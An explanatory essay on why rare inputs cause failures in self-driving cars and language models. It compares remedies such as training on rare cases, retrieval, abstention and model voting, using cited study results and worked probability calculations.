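Dangerous moments are so rare that almost all driving data contains no information about them, a problem Henry Liu and Shuo Feng named the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). If one second of driving in a million is dangerous, a batch of 10,000 seconds has a 99% chance of containing no dangerous second. A batch without one can't show how the car would handle danger or train it to do better. The problem also grows as the car improves, because if it crashes a tenth as often, measuring its crash rate with the same precision takes ten times as many miles.

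Simulation can get around part of this. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained the simulated traffic around a car to behave dangerously at well-chosen moments:

1. They built a model of ordinary traffic from recordings of human drivers.
2. They removed the uneventful stretches from the training data and joined up the moments when a crash was possible.
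3. On these moments, they trained the other vehicles to choose when to do something risky, such as cutting in.
4. They weighted each crash by how probable the risky behaviour would be in real traffic.

The last step is importance sampling, which researchers also use to estimate rare failures in language models. Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car among virtual vehicles on test tracks, and needed 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer miles than ordinary testing would have.

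This makes the miles more informative only about dangers that are in the traffic model. A simulation of vehicles cutting in wouldn't have revealed that a remote worker might misjudge a school bus. The method could probably have caught the fault from the September update, but only if the test had included stopped school buses.

### Is more driving data enough?

People who expect more data to solve the problem can point to the size of the fleets. Xu and colleagues kept about 0.03% of Waymo's logged miles as rare and difficult. If the same share applies to 271 million miles, about 81,000 of them contain such scenes, far more than any human driver will encounter. Developers can select these scenes for training, so the uninformative miles matter less than the curse of rarity suggests. When one car makes a mistake, its developer can also correct every car in the fleet. Waymo recorded the first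 school-bus error in September 2025 and had updated the whole fleet by mid-November.

Sceptics answer that progress takes more work as the remaining cases get rarer. Liu and Feng make this point about measurement and training, and by the Mobileye calculation, a case 100 times rarer could take 10,000 times as long to learn. The construction-zone incidents fit this view, since Waymo had at least 13 recorded examples by May and its cars were still entering closed lanes in November. They don't prove it, though, because Waymo hasn't published how it used those examples or how many closed lanes its cars handled correctly.

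The reports suggest that whether more training examples would help depends on which part of the software failed. More examples should help a car recognise unfamiliar construction zones. They would have helped less with the car that had already detected the flood, unless they also showed the right response. A network trained end to end on human driving could learn that response from recordings, but only if the recorded drivers behave well. At the bus stop in Austin, a system that copied the surrounding traffic would have learned to drive past.

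## What helps besides a larger model?

Extra training on rare cases is the best-supported way to reduce errors on rare inputs without a larger model, but someone has to find or make those cases first. Search tools help with rare facts if the search finds the right page. Letting a model decline to answer also helps, but models are often confident when they are wrong. Combining several models helps too, although they share many of their mistakes.

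### Training on the rare cases

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, tested this remedy on a task so simple that they could make as many rare cases as they liked. A network reads a string of instructions, most of them followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" means that it should remember the digit, and "ignore" means that it should disregard it. At "read", it has to give the digit from the most recent "write". For example:

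write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read ?

The answer is 1. The researchers trained transformers on strings of 256 instructions, of which about 80% were "ignore", 10% "write" and 10% "read". They then tested the models on sparse strings, with 98% "ignore", and dense strings, with only 10% "ignore". Sparse strings require a long memory because they can go many instructions without a "write". The chance that 100 instructions in a row contain no "write" is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, in a training string and 0.99^100, or 37%, in a sparse string.

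The standard network, with 19 million parameters, made no errors on ordinary test strings but made scattered errors on both unusual kinds. More ordinary training data or more training steps reduced the errors on sparse strings and increased those on dense ones. Network size had no consistent effect. Training on an equal mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense strings produced improvements that were orders of magnitude larger. In 6 of 25 runs, the network made no errors. The sparse test contained 353,875 "reads", so by the rule of three such a network's error rate on sparse strings is probably below 1 in 118,000.

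An older type of network, the LSTM, needed no rare examples. It reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. With only 133,000 parameters and a twentieth of the training, it made no errors in any of 100 runs. A different design can therefore remove some rare errors too, although Liu and colleagues say that combining the strengths of both types in a practical model is an open challenge. They suspect that the same weakness causes some reasoning errors in large language models, but they didn't test this.

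More recent work applies the same remedy to rare facts. An obscure fact may appear only once in Wikipedia, in a table row. In *AFCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract 313 million single facts from 6.7 million articles and write new summaries, paraphrases and questions around them. They then trained two models further on 20 billion tokens of this text. The table shows the models' accuracy on questions grouped by their subjects' monthly Wikipedia page views.

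| Monthly page views | 7 billion parameters | 7 billion, extra training | 32 billion parameters | 32 billion, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 25.1% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 40.3% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 11.6% | 20.6% | 16.0% | 26.6% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 19.6% | 26.1% | 29.0% | 36.8% |
| Over 10,000 | 50.6% | 49.9% | 56.7% | 58.1% |

The small model with extra training scored higher than the large one without it on subjects with up to 1,000 views, but lower on more popular subjects. More than half of the small model's gain on the least-viewed subjects doesn't depend on splitting the text into facts, because two older methods that rewrite whole passages raised its score to 32.5%. The models did better on the least-viewed subjects than on the next group, so page views are only a rough guide to difficulty.

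This training needn't displace much other training. When Wang and colleagues replaced 5 billion of 100 billion tokens in a later training stage with the new text, accuracy over all these questions rose from 23.2% to 26.1%. The average on 12 general tests rose by about a point, although five of the scores fell.

Invented examples can cover cases that the real data lacks. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 49,170 real case reports and 104,666 fictional ones, which language models wrote from lists of typical symptoms. In an experiment with a smaller model, the fictional cases raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points on diseases with no real cases in the training data. The finished model, with 32 billion parameters, included the right disease in its five suggestions for 42.5% of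 early-stage cases, compared with 35.5% for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

Adding more fictional cases improved accuracy slowly. Accuracy grew in proportion to the number of cases per disease raised to the power 0.082, so going from one case to 30 multiplied it by only about 1.3. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases were also missing from the training data because the databases listed no symptoms on which to base realistic cases.

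### Fixing failures one at a time

Developers can also wait for failures and fix each one. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that this can't make a system reliable if most of the risk comes from rare failures. It begins with a fire insurer that prevents every kind of fire it has seen and still goes bankrupt, because the rarest fires are so large that its expected loss is infinite. A commenter objected that real claims have an upper limit. The author agreed that the usual difficulty is many different rare events, not a few enormous ones.

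The post's second example fits that description better. If a self-driving car has 100 subsystems, and any six can interact to cause a new problem, there are about 1.2 billion groups of six that could fail, far too many to repair one by one. The post's figure of 100^6, or a trillion, is too high because it counts the same six subsystems many times in different orders. But as another commenter pointed out, having many possible failures doesn't mean that any of them is likely.

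The argument therefore depends on how the failures are distributed. Suppose that there are a million types of failure, and that the type of rank r has a rate proportional to 1/r. The share of failures that disappears when you fix the k most common types is:

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000)

| Types fixed | Failures removed | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 80% |
| 100 | 36% | 64% |
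| 1,000 | 52% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 32% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 16% |

Each tenfold increase in repairs removes another 16% of the original failures. Removing 99% of them would take about 866,000 repairs. Someone also has to see each type of failure before it can be repaired. If the system initially fails 1,000 times a day, the 1,000th most common type of failure appears about every two weeks, and the rarest appears about once in 39 years.

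Fixing the most common failure types helps much more if the rates fall more steeply. With rates proportional to 1/r², fixing the 1,000 most common types removes 99.94% of failures. The post has no data on which curve real systems follow.

The picture also changes if one repair cures many types. Suppose that each repair also removes a random 0.1% of all the other types. After 1,000 repairs, the share of failures left is no longer 48% but at most:

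48% × 0.999^1,000 ≈ 18%

Trained models do sometimes generalise in this way. Chen and colleagues' diagnostic model also improved on diseases for which they could not write fictional cases. Waymo's repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes is less encouraging, and its school-bus fault shows that an update can also add a new type of failure.

The acceptable number of failures depends on the use. One commenter noted that large technology companies build complex software by fixing bugs as they appear. The author replied that this software is still full of bugs, which those companies can tolerate because the bugs rarely kill anyone.

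Researchers can also correct facts in a language model by editing its parameters directly. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes these methods as effective for individual facts but unable to handle a whole collection of documents.

### Looking things up

A model doesn't have to store a rare fact if it can look it up. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of text for passages related to a question and adds them to the model's input. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested this on questions about subjects of varying popularity. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% and GPT-3 scored only 19%. A model with 2.7 billion parameters that used retrieval beat GPT-3 without retrieval. But on popular subjects, retrieval sometimes made large models worse because the passages it found were misleading.

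Retrieval can also help with rare words. In an August 2026 study, Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, gave GPT-2 models a store of passages from training text. Before each prediction, a program found the 16 stored contexts most similar to the current one and checked which word had followed each. It then combined the two sources:

probability of a word = 0.25 × estimate from the stored examples + 0.75 × the model's own estimate

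As in White and Arase's test, the models had to prefer the grammatical sentence in each pair, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results for the larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Construction | Common words, no retrieval | Common words, retrieval | Rare words, no retrieval | Rare words, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb agreement | 96% | 95% | 71% | 83% |
| Questions with words like "who" | 93% | 93% | 69% | 74% |
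| Relative clauses | 89% | 95% | 41% | 70% |

Retrieval narrowed the gap between common and rare words on all three constructions but didn't close it. It helped most when the stored examples had the same sentence structure as the test sentence. Examples with only a similar meaning were mostly useless. Liu and Kim chose the settings in the table partly because they worked well on rare words, so the reported gains may be slightly too high. The benefit for current models is probably smaller, since the much larger models that White and Arase tested lost little accuracy on very rare words.

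In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) found that the same kind of retrieval improved the prediction of common words but not of rare ones. The two results are compatible, because predicting a rare word is a different task from choosing between two sentences that contain it. A rare word follows few of the stored contexts, so a search will seldom return it. But a similar sentence made of other words can still show which structure is correct.

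Current chatbots can search the web. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, since updated with tests from August 2026) tested four models on 783 questions about dated facts from before their training data ended. Search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5% to 90.7% and the smaller GPT-5-mini's from 52.3% to 84.6%, so the smaller model with search beat the larger one without it. However, these facts weren't chosen for being rare.

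Search can raise or lower a model's accuracy, depending on the quality of the search. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% on questions about fast-changing facts without search. It scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool, but only 36.1% and 41.0% with two others.

Searches are also harder for rare subjects. *Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) tested whether models could match a name in a captioned picture to the right Wikipedia article. Retrieval helped on rare subjects. Across all subjects, it raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from 84.2% to 87.9%, but lowered that of the version that answered directly, from 83.5% to 82.9%. Failed searches caused 72% of the best system's remaining errors.

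Some of these failures happen because the collection being searched doesn't contain the subject. In *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026), this caused 26% of the failures in a system that answers questions about pictures. Even with retrieval, the system's accuracy was 74.3% on the most popular subjects and 41.2% on the rarest.

In other cases the right page exists but the search program misses it. Many search programs turn each text into a list of numbers and look for lists similar to the one for the query. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, found that such programs consistently miss certain subjects. One widely used program ranked a randomly chosen subject among the top 50 of 800 candidates for only about 11% of the queries related to it, compared with the 6% expected from picking 50 at random. Adding background information to the pages most at risk improved the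 search results, so developers can fix some of these failures before anyone asks a question.

### Declining to answer

A model can also avoid an error by declining to answer or by passing the question to a person. This reduces the number of wrong answers but also the number of useful ones. Two figures describe the trade-off:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective error = wrong answers / questions answered

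Suppose again that 1% of inputs are rare, and that a model gets 40% of those and 1% of the common ones wrong.

| Rule | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 1.39% |
| Decline 1% of inputs at random | 99% | 1.39% |
| Decline every rare input | 99% | 1.00% |
| Decline half of the rare inputs and 1% of the common ones | 98.5% | 1.20% |

The benefit depends on whether the system can tell which inputs are risky. The usual signal is the model's confidence. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* tests this signal by asking models to state their confidence as a percentage and comparing it with how often they are right. But even a perfect match isn't enough. In the example, a model that stated 98.61% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence would be useless for deciding which questions to decline.

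Models seem to have some ability to detect when a subject is obscure. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared models' statements about popular and obscure subjects. From the most to the least popular group, the share of known facts that GPT-5.4 included fell from 38.7% to 24.2%, but the share of its statements that were correct fell only from 79.2% to 75.7%. It mostly gave less information rather than more false information. DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy fell much further, from 63.0% to 51.2%. Even GPT-5.4 was wrong in about a quarter of its statements on obscure subjects, so it still often made statements it should have withheld.

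Kale found that web search made models' answers more accurate but their stated confidence less reliable, because the models became overconfident when they could search.

A system can instead use a signal from outside the model. The method in *When Not to Trust Language Models* looks up a subject only if its Wikipedia page has few views. This raised accuracy by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3. A developer could use the same signal to decide which questions to send to a person, but it works only for subjects with a measured popularity, so it can't identify odd sentences or altered images.

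People don't always catch a model's errors either, as the remote worker who misjudged the school bus in the Waymo case showed. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 84 doctors to diagnose rare diseases using internet search, either alone or with a model. Among the 76 who finished, those with the model were right in 49.4% of cases, compared with 28.0% for those with search alone. But when doctors with the model were wrong, they were highly confident 65.9% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the other group. Multiplying each group's error rate by these percentages gives highly confident wrong diagnoses in about 33% of all cases with the model and 20% without it, even though doctors with the model made fewer errors overall.

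### Combining models or sensors

If several models answer the same question, the majority can outvote a mistake. Suppose that three models are each wrong 10% of the time, and that any two wrong answers agree. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Now suppose that all the models fail together on 5% of questions. To keep each model's error rate at 10%, they must fail independently on 5.3% of the other questions. Voting can't correct the shared failures, so the majority is wrong with probability:

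0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 5.8%

| Questions that all models fail together | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 11 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 5.0% |

If the models' errors are independent, going from 3 models to 11 almost eliminates mistakes in the vote. Adding models doesn't remove the errors they share, so the error rate only falls to the rate of those shared errors. Kelly and colleagues found many shared failures among models from competing companies, so real votes are probably closer to the lower rows.

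In the flip-flop experiments, error rates on unusual strings varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. One option is to train several networks and keep the one that does best on rare inputs, but that would be very expensive with a large language model. Another is to have the networks vote, which Liu and colleagues didn't test.

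The same arithmetic applies to sensors. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. If heavy rain makes both miss the same obstacle once in 10,000, the combined miss rate is at least one in 10,000. A car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. Combining sensors helps most when they fail for different reasons, and it doesn't help when the car detects the hazard but responds wrongly.

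### Which remedy suits which error

The table combines these results with the evidence on syntax, hidden objects and perturbations from earlier sections. A dash means that none of the studies described so far tested that combination, though others may have.

| Remedy | Rare facts | Unusual syntax | Hidden objects | Adversarial perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on rare cases | Large gains, but most answers about the rarest subjects are still wrong | Small models recognised a rare phrase better after seeing examples | A specialised counter improved but still made large errors | Adversarial training helps most, but makes models less accurate on ordinary images |
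| Fix failures one at a time | Works for single facts, not for whole collections | — | — | — |
| Look things up | Helps if the collection contains the fact and the search finds it | Narrowed the gap for rare words in GPT-2 models | — | — |
| Decline to answer | Some models say less about obscure subjects, but still make many errors | — | — | Confidence is a poor guide, at least for an early network |
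| Combine models or sensors | — | — | — | Changes made for one network often fool others, which weakens voting |
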